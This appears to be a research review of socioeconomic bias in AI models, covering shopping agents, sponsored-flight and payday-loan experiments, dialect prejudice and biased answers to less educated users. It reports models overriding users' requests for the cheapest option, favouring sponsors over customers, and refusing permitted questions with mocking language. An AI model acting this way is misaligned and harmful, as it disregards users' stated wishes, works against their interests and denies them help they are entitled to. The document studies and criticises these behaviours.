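| Neighbourhood | Median home value of $2.1 million | Renewal of rent assistance |

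The agents chose from three fixed lists of 200 options. The flights, from Denver to Chicago, cost $91 to $883. The health insurance plans, for a single person in one Colorado ZIP code, cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The PhD programmes, in computer science, had net costs from minus $20,000 to $61,000 a year, where a negative cost means that the student received more than they paid. The agent had to search the list and return five recommendations. Prices were the same for everyone, so the agent could change what a user paid only by recommending different options.

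In each request, the user stated no preference, asked for the cheapest option, asked for the best quality, or set a price limit, such as $200 for a flight. The user also gave one of five reasons that did not hint at their wealth, such as "I'm planning ahead for next year".

The researchers also varied the agent's access to information about the user across 14 conditions. In the first three, the agent had no personal data, the whole profile in its instructions, or a tool for looking up each trait. Five more conditions used the same tool with one trait blocked. In the other six, the agent saw the inbox and could open all ten emails, at most eight, six, four or two, or none. There were 324,480 runs with some access to personal data, covering 32 users, 20 requests, 13 conditions, three kinds of purchase and 13 models. The control runs bring the total to about 325,000.

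### How much more the wealthy paid

The table shows the gap in average recommended price between wealthy and poor users for eight of the models when the agent could look up every trait.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Too few valid results |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
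| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of purchase that had enough valid results. A looser criterion would count more models, since 11 of the 13 had a price gap of at least $74 between the flights they recommended to wealthier and less wealthy users. More capable models were no fairer. Among the reliable results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gaps for flights and insurance, and within the Claude and GPT-5 families the flight gap mostly grew with model size.

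Priyanshu and colleagues cite GPT-5-nano as evidence that an agent can read about a user's finances without acting on them. It looked up the user's finances in 87% of runs, yet the flights it chose showed almost no gap between richer and poorer users. But its gap for PhD programmes was more than twice GPT-5.5's, so it ignored wealth only when choosing flights.

Most of the gap came from agents recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with recommendations from an agent that had no personal data, the average recommended flight cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for poor users, though the $14 difference could be due to chance. The decreases may be smaller because agents already choose fairly cheap options for users they know nothing about.

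OpenAI disputes how far the results apply to its products, saying that the version of ChatGPT in the test differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. OpenAI's point is reasonable, because the researchers reached the models through developer interfaces and supplied their own tools and neutral instructions. A finished product may have instructions that prevent this steering. The results are more directly relevant to other companies that build agents on the same interfaces.

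### When the user asks for the cheapest flight

When a user asks for the cheapest option, an agent has little reason to guess at their taste. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 mostly complied, and the average prices of the flights they recommended to wealthy and poor users differed by $20 and $21. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. This $208 gap is wider than its average gap of $177 across all four kinds of request.

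Even a perfect agent's recommendations would average more than $91, because it had to recommend five flights and only the first could be the cheapest. That can't explain the difference between rich and poor users, since the agents chose from the same 200 flights for both. The agents rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed cost against anything else, and usually just presented the more expensive flights.

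Claude's overall gap of $198 is an average over all four kinds of request, so it understates the gap for some of them. If the gap was $20 when the user asked for the cheapest flight and almost zero when the request included a price limit, it must have averaged about $390 for the other two kinds.

Setting a price limit reduced the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" flight. With a limit, the gap fell close to zero in most of the capable models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the exception. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for this particular user, whereas "under $200" means the same for everybody. Asking for the most comfortable flight raised prices for both groups but did not close the gap.

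### What the agent reads and what the user hides

The flight gap depended heavily on which personal data the agent could reach.

| Access to personal data | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five traits | $198 | $177 | $92 | $107 |
| Finances hidden | $4 | $17 | −$1 | −$11 |
| Employment hidden | $224 | $197 | $123 | $117 |
| Subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $0 | $1 |
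| Two emails | $248 | $175 | $149 | $68 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $91 | $41 | $23 |

An agent that could open only two emails often steered its user more than one that could read the whole inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails in 97% of the two-email runs, so it had little else to base its decision on. As Priyanshu and colleagues suggest, reading the other eight emails probably diluted the financial signal.

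The design may partly explain the dilution. The five traits vary independently, so a user with $847,000 in capital gains can also be facing eviction and a review of their eligibility for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. In a real inbox, most of the clues would be consistent, and reading more of them might make the agent surer of the user's wealth. But a real inbox also holds thousands of newsletters and receipts, and an agent might never open the tax return.

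Hiding the user's finances nearly eliminated the gap. This was almost inevitable because the wealthy and poor groups had identical mixes of the other four traits, so an agent that couldn't see the financial trait had no way to tell them apart. The remaining gaps, from −$11 to $17 for flights across all 13 models, therefore show how much the figures vary by chance. They also suggest that the two smallest effects, flight gaps of $13 and $14, are indistinguishable from zero.

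Outside the experiment, an executive in an expensive suburb usually has money, and an agent could guess this without access to the executive's bank account, much as Gemini changed its medical advice based on a ZIP code alone. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding single traits is not enough, because agents can reconstruct wealth from correlated ones. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it because the users' traits were uncorrelated. The inbox results don't establish it either, because the financial emails stated the user's income.

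Hiding the wrong trait can widen the gaps. In the experiment, hiding employment widened the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models and increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. With one fewer trait to consider, the agents seem to have given more weight to finances. Someone who hides their job title from an agent but leaves their bank statements readable might therefore be steered more than if they had hidden nothing.

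### Whether poorer users got worse options

A wealthy user who pays $198 more for a flight may have lost $198 or bought a more comfortable journey. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the price gap alone doesn't show clearly whether anyone is better or worse off. Judging who is harmed also requires knowing what each group was offered.

Wealthy users tended to get better products as well as more expensive ones. Their flights were more often direct, in a higher cabin class or with a premium airline. Their insurance plans tended to have more comprehensive cover and lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). Their PhD programmes tended to rank higher, while the agents more often pointed poorer users towards fully funded programmes. The paper describes these differences in quality but does not give their size, so the harm to poorer users is hard to estimate.

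Insurance is the clearest case in which recommending the option with the lower upfront price can cost a poor person money. Suppose one plan costs $250 a month with a $7,000 deductible, another costs $450 a month with a $1,500 deductible, and both pay for everything above the deductible. Someone who needs no care pays $3,000 a year under the first and $5,400 under the second. Someone who needs $10,000 of care pays $10,000 under the first and $6,900 under the second. The plan with the lower premium therefore suits a healthy person but not a chronically ill one, whatever their income.

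The researchers varied health as well as wealth, but they do not report whether agents recommended high deductibles to users who were both poor and ill. They do report that the effect of wealth depended little on the other traits, which suggests that agents still offered poor users less cover than wealthy users when both had the same chronic illness.

Poorer users were offered less than wealthy users, but their insurance recommendations cost about the same as those for a user the agent knew nothing about. They lost little when the agent read their inboxes if its default choice suits most people, but if more cover would have served them better, they missed an improvement that wealthy users received.

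Pointing poorer students towards funded PhD programmes is sensible unless it keeps strong applicants from hearing about the highest-ranked programmes. Models created the same risk when they suggested less prestigious universities to students described as low-class.

### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a commercial motive, which the experiments with Alex lacked. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Washington, had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The instructions to favour certain sponsoring airlines were worded more like a suggestion than an order. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to choose between a sponsored economy flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $699.

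The prompts signalled SES mainly by occupation. High-SES customers included a neurosurgeon and a partner in a consulting firm, and low-SES customers included a fast-food worker and a warehouse worker. Models recommended the sponsored flight to high-SES customers 64.1% of the time and to low-SES customers 48.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time overall.

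The average hides large differences between models. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 62 points and Gemini 3 Pro one of 57, while Claude Opus 4.5 had a gap of only 2. Three weaker models recommended the sponsored flight slightly more often to low-SES customers. (The paper's introduction gives Gemini's rates as 74% and 27%, but the appendix gives 65% and 8%, which match both the 57-point gap and the model's reported average.)

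The test has a confound, because the customers also had different reasons to travel. High-SES customers were going to a concert, a professional retreat or a summer holiday. Low-SES customers were dealing with an urgent apartment problem or a relative whose care had fallen through. A model might offer the cheaper flight to anyone in an emergency, whatever their job.

A follow-up experiment makes money a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues told the models how much the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn. They then fitted this formula to the models' choices:

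probability of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, and β and γ measure how much it responds to the customer's interests and the company's. Dividing by wealth makes the same extra cost matter more for a poorer customer. An extra $700 is 70% of $1,000 but only 0.35% of $200,000. A positive β therefore means the model recommends the sponsored flight less often to poorer customers. When the models reasoned before answering, β was positive for 20 of the 22 whose results the paper lists, and highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.57. The response to commission was weaker and less consistent.

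Wealthier customers were steered to the sponsored flight more often, but poorer ones may have been hurt more. At the midpoints of the price ranges, that flight cost about $750 extra. If everyone followed the advice, high-SES customers would lose an average of about $480 each and low-SES customers about $365. Losing $365 would still be harder for a fast-food worker than losing $480 would be for a neurosurgeon.

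Some models also put more pressure on poorer customers in another experiment, where the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the model to book it. When it reasoned first, Llama 4 Maverick brought up the sponsored alternative to 53% of low-SES customers and 31% of high-SES ones, and Qwen3 Next did so to 55% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro brought it up less often to low-SES customers (66%) than to high-SES ones (93%).

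The clearest harm to people short of money appeared in an experiment on payday loans, which are small, short-term, very expensive loans. Users asked for help with problems such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent. The models had instructions to promote two payday lenders when they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders in at least 60% of answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1%. The experiment had no wealthy comparison group, so it is not evidence that models treat poor users differently. But wealthy people seldom ask how to cover the rent, so any harm from such recommendations would fall mainly on the poor.

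Users can sometimes protect themselves with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models and added four such requests. The most effective one reduced the average rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. Instructions from the website were less reliable. When told to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended the sponsored flight more often than before.

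### The dispute over tailoring purchases to wealth

The case for tailoring is strongest when the user has stated no preference. If someone asks only for "a flight", the agent has to guess what they would like, and wealth is a reasonable clue. A chief executive would expect a human assistant not to book them a middle seat on a flight with two stops. Poorer users also benefit from seeing affordable options first, just as people in financial hardship benefit from advice to save less.

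In View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel writer Gary Leff similarly objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best one, when a more expensive flight from New York to Mumbai may be better and a wealthy customer may happily pay more for a preferred airline. He also argues that the models were only following instructions.

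Neither objection fully explains the results. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so the sponsored flight was no better on average than the other one. The instructions explain why models recommended sponsored flights at all, but not why they recommended them more often to the neurosurgeon than to the warehouse worker, because the instructions did not mention the customer's class.

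The first objection to tailoring is that the agent can override the user's request. Priyanshu and colleagues are right that recommending a more expensive flight to a wealthy person who asked for the cheapest one goes against that person's wishes. They also object to how the agent learns about the user's wealth. Under the principle of contextual integrity, information should be used only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. A person who lets an agent sort their email has not obviously agreed to let it use their tax return to choose flights, even if they like the result.

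An agent can also tailor its suggestions to assumptions about taste that have little to do with what the user can afford. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) examined which venues models suggest to different users who ask about the same neighbourhood. It distinguishes helpful personalisation, such as suggesting a more expensive restaurant to someone who can pay for it, from bias, meaning expectations about what "people like that" prefer. A student on a small budget may still want to visit the city's most popular museum, and if it is free, her income is no reason to leave it out of the suggestions.

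The two sides disagree more about who should decide when a user's wealth matters than about whether it ever should. If an agent shows a wealthy user the $91 flight next to the $601 one and explains why it prefers the second, the user can reject the agent's guess. The agents in these experiments rarely gave users that chance. Poorer users need it too, because they can't decide that an insurance plan with better cover is worth the money if they never see it.

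Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. It notes that no rule currently requires these companies to disclose conflicts of interest. The duty would clearly apply to a booking site that earns commission on the flights its assistant recommends, but it is less clear how it would apply to Alex's agent, which had no sponsor and nothing to gain from the more expensive ticket. To cover that case, the duty would have to require agents to follow a user's stated wishes as well as avoid serving someone else's interests.

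## Accent, dialect and writing style as signs of class

The way people speak is a sign of their class, even if they never mention a job, a school or an address. The American linguist William Labov demonstrated this in New York department stores, in research he completed in 1964. As Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) recount in *Classist Tools*, he asked staff for things on the fourth floor and counted how often they dropped the "r" in "fourth" and "floor". He used each store's status as a proxy for the class of its staff, and found that staff in higher-status stores dropped fewer r's.

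Because everyone said the same two words, Labov could compare pronunciation without worrying about what people chose to talk about. His measure of class was rougher, since a clerk in an expensive store may have earned little more than one in a cheap store and may just have picked up the customers' way of speaking. The "r" also doesn't signal the same class everywhere, as the most prestigious accent in England drops it. A way of speaking signals class only to people who know which groups speak that way. A language model could learn these associations from novels and scripts that give certain spellings and phrases to certain kinds of characters.

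Kraus and colleagues found that people with hiring experience judge a candidate's competence partly by how they speak. A model might do the same, and it might also misinterpret lower-class speakers or give them worse answers.

### How well language tools handle lower-class speech

For *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry and colleagues collected about 95,000 lines from 19 American and British films and television series. Three people who knew the shows labelled each one by its main characters' class, race and region. The researchers used fiction because recording real people and their class is intrusive, and because scriptwriters usually give characters a recognisable class. The tools they tested are several years old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

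Three speech recognition programs transcribed the soundtracks, and the researchers counted how many words differed from the subtitles. In the American shows, the programs made fewer errors for higher-class characters and for white characters. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some companies use AI to transcribe job interviews and score the answers, and the leading transcription programs mistranscribe Black people much more often than white people. If a program garbles an applicant's answer, the applicant can lose marks even if the scoring model is not biased against any accent.

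The second test measured perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. High perplexity means the text is unlike the model's training data. The table gives the average perplexity for the American shows.

| Main characters | Class | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Lower | 329 |
| Black | Middle and upper | 260 |
| White | Lower | 275 |
| White | Lower and middle | 343 |
| White | Middle | 229 |
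| White | Middle and upper | 206 |
| White | Upper | 302 |

Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but their figures only partly support this. The models were worse at predicting upper-class white shows than lower-class white ones. Each figure also depends on very few shows. The only American show labelled simply "upper" is *Arrested Development*, a comedy with eccentric dialogue. The gap between the two Black groups largely comes from comparing a family sitcom, *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, with two serious dramas.

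Finally, four grammar correctors edited the lines. The paper reports that they changed lines from lower-class shows more often, but it describes this as a count of corrected lines. Lower-class shows contributed about 24,000 lines and upper-class shows about 10,000, so a raw count would be higher for lower-class shows even if the tools corrected all the shows' lines at the same rate. The average size of the corrections is better evidence. It was smallest for upper-class shows in all four tools, with no steady trend among the other classes.

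Some of the corrections changed the meaning. In *Trainspotting*, a film about Scottish heroin users, a character says he is "off the skag", meaning off heroin, and one tool changed this to "off the grid". The same tool changed "my family are" to "my family is" in *The Crown*, a series about the British royal family, but that correction reflects a difference between British and American usage, not class.

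Scripted speech can show that tools have trouble with speech that audiences recognise as lower-class, but not how often the tools fail real people, because actors may exaggerate an accent and writers may add slang for effect. Differences in subject matter may also affect the results. Cercas Curry and colleagues note that most of the highly rated American shows about Black characters revolve around the drug trade, so a model's errors may come more from the vocabulary of drug dealing than from the characters' dialect.

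Cercas Curry and colleagues also couldn't separate the speakers, so they gave every line the class of its show. For example, a judge's remarks in *When They See Us*, a drama about five wrongly convicted teenagers, count as lower-class speech. They argue that this mixing probably hides some of the real difference between classes. That seems right for the mislabelled lines, but labelling each speaker would not remove the differences in genre and subject between shows.

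### How models judge people who write in dialect

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and three colleagues published *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* in *Nature*. They gave models text in African American English, without stating the writer's race, and examined what the models associated with the writer. Later studies have built on this method. According to *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), the models showed little bias when the prompt named the race, but substantial prejudice when only the dialect implied it.

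Bui and colleagues, including Hofmann, applied the idea to seven regional varieties of German, such as Bavarian and Low German. They took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles written in these varieties and made a standard German version of each. They then had ten models compare two writers. In half the tests, they told the model that one wrote in dialect and the other in standard German. In the other half, they only showed it a passage by each.

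In the association task, the model matched ten adjectives, such as "illiterate" and "scholarly", with the two writers. The bias score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

bias = (share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype) + (share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite) − 1

If four of the dialect writer's five adjectives mean "uneducated" and four of the standard writer's five mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern.

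In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation, such as sending one to a careers stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. A score of 0.5 here means that 75 out of 100 decisions followed the stereotype.

The researchers tested six traits that people associate with dialect speakers: uneducated, careless, closed-minded, quick-tempered, rural and friendly. Of the 120 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, 113 showed a significant bias in the association task and 117 in the decision task. The association with poor education was among the strongest. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for it in the association task when given only the passages, and 0.91 in the decision task. The second score means that the model gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education in more than 95% of its decisions.

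These scores measure how consistently a model's choices lean one way, but not how much the dialect influences them. As in the hiring tests that forbid ties, even a slight preference could produce a score near 1. An employer would also see the writers' qualifications, and Bui and colleagues did not test whether the preference persists when both writers have a medical degree.

To test whether the bias arose because models treat dialect as badly spelled German, researchers randomly changed letters or words in standard German passages, altering about half the words. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against dialect than against the scrambled text, although the difference was not significant for every model. The models therefore seem to recognise dialect as more than a collection of mistakes.

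Friendliness is the only favourable trait of the six, and the two tasks gave opposite results for it. In the association task, the models more often called the dialect writer unfriendly. In the decision task, when matching new colleagues, their choices fit the human stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly. The models' negative judgements of ability are more consistent than their judgements of warmth, which depend on how the question is asked. The same is true of their judgements of poor people.

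Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task, when models were given only the passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, including its stereotypes, so greater capability alone should not be expected to remove the bias.

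Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found about race. Bui and colleagues note that developers' safety work concentrates on racism and sexism and mostly overlooks dialect. If so, a model may have learned to be careful about the word "Black" but not "Bavarian". Models seem to be less careful about class labels than about race or gender, but more careful than about dialect labels, since Claude Sonnet 4 refused far fewer of Guey and colleagues' hiring questions about class than about gender.

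### How far dialect stands for class

A dialect can reveal a person's region, race and class at once. In Germany, it is mainly a sign of region. According to Bui and colleagues, more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, which is too many for dialect to show that a speaker is poor. Some surgeons in Munich speak Bavarian, for example. Two of the seven varieties in the study, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian, are usually counted as separate languages, so speaking them also suggests that a person belongs to a small minority.

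Class may still play a part in the German results. Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern of bias for all seven varieties. If the models were relying on regional reputations, Bavarian, from one of Germany's richest states, should do noticeably better on education. The similarity suggests that the models generally associate non-standard language with low education, a component of SES. But they also link dialect with the countryside, so the association with low education might come from a stereotype that rural people have less schooling.

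If a model prefers standard American English to African American English, the cause may be the speaker's presumed race, the dialect's low prestige, or both. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the two. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models with downloadable weights judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. The researchers measured how strongly each model favoured words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found that models associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

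The Nigerian pair, Pidgin and standard English, is the useful addition for studying class. Both suggest a Nigerian writer, so a preference for standard English would be hard to attribute to race and would more likely reflect prestige. Prestige is not quite the same as class, because Nigerians of many backgrounds speak Pidgin, often with friends, and use standard English for formal business. A model might therefore rate a tenant who writes in Pidgin lower for seeming too casual. Orji says that any difference must come from the dialect "and nothing else". The wording does differ only in dialect, but that does not show what about the dialect affects the model's output.

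In Smith's *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), Abdullah says that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities the model gives to words. That is a good reason to measure the probabilities directly, but a model normally draws its words from them, so a large bias should also appear in the output if an auditor repeats the same request often enough.

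A clearer test of class bias would follow Labov and compare people from the same city and ethnic group. These could be two white New Yorkers, one who drops the "r" and one who pronounces it, or two Londoners with different accents. Both would say the same sentence, and the model would judge them from recordings, because most of these differences disappear in ordinary spelling. None of the three dialect studies made such a comparison, so they are better evidence of bias against non-standard language than of bias against the working class.

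Models that process recorded speech could be tested this way, and their advice may need checking more than their judgements. *Voice-Induced open-ended Bias Evaluation*, or *VIBE* (2026), measured how much such models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. In recordings of 24 speakers with different first languages, the average score was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates. The accents were foreign, so the scores don't directly measure class bias, but they suggest that an audit limited to hiring would miss much of the effect of accent.

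### How requests differ by class

The best evidence on how people of different classes write to chatbots comes from *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025), which surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 requests they had sent. It measured class with the MacArthur ladder, counting rungs 1 to 3 as lower, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

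| Class | Average length of request | Concreteness (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 27.0 words | 2.66 |
| Middle | 22.3 words | 2.63 |
| Upper | 18.4 words | 2.57 |

Lower-class users were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you". They used chatbots less often, and more for brainstorming, conversation and general knowledge, while middle- and upper-class users used them more for writing, coding and data analysis.

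Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class users need fewer words because they have wider vocabularies, but their own measures of vocabulary showed no significant difference between classes. Practice could instead explain the shorter requests, since upper-class users send more of them and may have learned what they can leave out. The classes also use models for different tasks, and some requests, such as "Fix this code", are short regardless of who types them.

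A simple program trained to guess a user's class from a single request did only a little better than always guessing the most common class, with an F1 score of 0.39 compared with 0.25. A single message therefore gives a chatbot little evidence of the user's class unless it mentions money or work. A long message history would probably reveal more.

The survey did not measure the answers, so it can't show that lower-class users got worse help. Longer and more concrete requests might work better if the extra words explain the problem. Inexperience with AI is a more likely disadvantage. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, requests written by people who had never used AI for financial advice led to less wealth at age 60.

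### Whether models adopt a user's style

A person who asks a model to finish a message usually wants the result to sound like them. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models match a writer's style. They asked four models, including GPT-5, to complete Reddit posts and YouTube captions from the first 25 words. They then compared each completion with what the person had written, using 94 measures of style such as word length and the share of pronouns.

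The models adapted only slightly, and telling them to keep the same style, tone and diction made little difference. Telling them the writer's class made them adapt more, but often too much. All four then used shorter words than lower-class writers really used, and longer words than upper-class writers did. Mistral and Qwen also wrote shorter texts for lower-class writers and longer ones for upper-class writers, although lower-class writers actually wrote longer texts than upper-class writers. A user who mentions being working class might therefore get back a caricature of working-class writing.

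According to the abstract, models are better at imitating the upper-class style. The evidence is one experiment with one model, Gemma, which came closer to upper-class writing after seeing the first 80 words of a Reddit post. This is too little to support a claim about language models in general.

The study also inferred class from subject matter. Its lower-class writers posted in forums about poverty, benefits and frugal living, while its upper-class writers discussed hobbies such as golf and sailing. An interest in saving money or in golf doesn't establish a person's class. The two groups wrote quite similarly, differing in average reading level by about a seventh of a school year. This left little for a model to adapt to, and real working-class and upper-class writing could differ more.

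### Answers to less educated users

A model can insult a user by imitating them. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports examples from tests of GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. The models answered 1,000 school-level science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Before each question, the prompt included a short introduction from the user. One user was Jimmy from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Another was Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate.

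All three models answered the misconception questions significantly less accurately for less educated users than when the prompt contained no introduction. But Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in dialect, occupation, sex and hobbies as well as education, so the researchers ran a further test with pairs of introductions that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that test.

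| Model and questions | No introduction | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
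| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Education made no clear difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Claude was about 2.4 percentage points less accurate for the less educated American on both sets of questions. For the less educated Iranian, the drop was 11 points on misconceptions and 25 on science, so the largest drops came from low education and foreign origin together. Llama's science score fell by 12 to 23 points after any introduction, and the model was more accurate for the less educated American than for the more educated one. This looks more like a small model's difficulty with added text than a bias against less educated users.

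Refusals followed a similar pattern. Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when questions came with no introduction. It would not tell a less educated Russian user which bombs release a much larger share of their energy as heat than conventional ones do, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When the same question came with no introduction, it answered that they were nuclear bombs.

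Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. The share of all answers affected is much smaller. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, so if the 43.74% figure also applies to this group, about 5% of their questions received a condescending or mocking refusal (0.109 × 0.437 ≈ 0.048).

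The researchers think biases in the training data may be partly responsible, and suggest that training with human ratings could also have contributed. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, which would teach a model to give less educated users the answers they expect. The training may also discourage a model from answering when it might mislead someone. Claude told one user that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

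Several of the quoted answers suggest instead that Claude took the introduction as a part to play. Asked about investing, it replied that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". Asked about a type of egg, it wrote that biology was not a priority for "us country folk". Someone with Alexei's or Jimmy's background might well not know the answer, so a model imitating them would get more questions wrong. If so, the user would still feel mocked, but developers would need to stop the model from answering as if it were the user, as well as fix any prejudice.

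Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, and developers have since replaced the three it tested. The question has also become more practical. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that few people in 2024 began a science question with their life story, but they point out that ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about a user across conversations. If a user once mentioned leaving school at 16, that detail could now accompany every later question without the user knowing. A new test could put that remark in an earlier conversation, in ordinary English and without details such as a village or fishing rod, and check whether the answers get worse.

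## Why class is measured less often than race or gender

### How large the shortage is

The best-known count of research on class in language technology comes from Cercas Curry and colleagues. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP), for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "blue collar" in titles and abstracts. They found 78 papers, but many mentioned class only in passing, and about 20 remained once those were removed. (The text gives both 20 and 21, and the table lists 21.)

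The table marks only one of these papers as being about bias, and it covered caste and occupation. Four are about language technology in poorer countries and do not model how language varies with class. In three, researchers collected information on people's status but never used it. Most of the others link language to status, for example by predicting a Twitter user's income.

The search missed work published outside the archive, and most class audits of language models came out after the search, so a count today would be higher. *NLP for Social Good* (2025) still relied on the 2024 figure and called the literature on poverty and class "rather limited". In 2026, Kumar and colleagues called socioeconomic bias "significantly underexplored", although they were introducing a new test, which gave them a reason to say so.

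A newer search of the same archive, reported in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025), found 4,140 papers that mention stereotypes. Of these, 54.1% mention gender stereotypes, 25.8% mention racial stereotypes and 16.4% mention stereotypes about regions or nationalities. The paper gives no figure for class, but describes socioeconomic conditions and disability as less well represented. The two searches used different methods, so their totals can't be compared directly.

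Two studies by AI companies also left out class. Anthropic's 2023 study of discrimination in language model decisions varied age, gender and race across 70 kinds of decision. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used people's names to test for differences by gender and race.

The companies also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, give overall scores on BBQ, which includes questions about SES. An overall score can hide a weakness on class. Questions about SES alone make up about 12% of BBQ. If a model answered 90% of those correctly and 99% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be about 98%.

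### Whether class is too hard to measure

One proposed reason is that class takes several questions to measure, some of them intrusive. The 21 papers that Cercas Curry and colleagues found are consistent with this, since most used simpler measures. Nine used income, five used education (some used both), and one used restaurant prices. Eight had figures only for a whole country, state, county or neighbourhood, which don't distinguish rich residents from poor ones.

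Class is difficult to measure, but it can be done. Bassignana and colleagues used the MacArthur ladder and also asked chatbot users about their education, occupation, housing and hobbies, and about their parents' education and occupations. A researcher with less time could use the ladder alone, since it is a single question and doesn't require anyone to reveal their salary.

Class information is harder to add to social media data, because researchers can't go back and ask the people who wrote it. Some users list an occupation in their profile, but Cercas Curry and colleagues note that these tend to be prestigious ones. A dataset built from such profiles would underrepresent people in lower-status jobs, such as cleaners.

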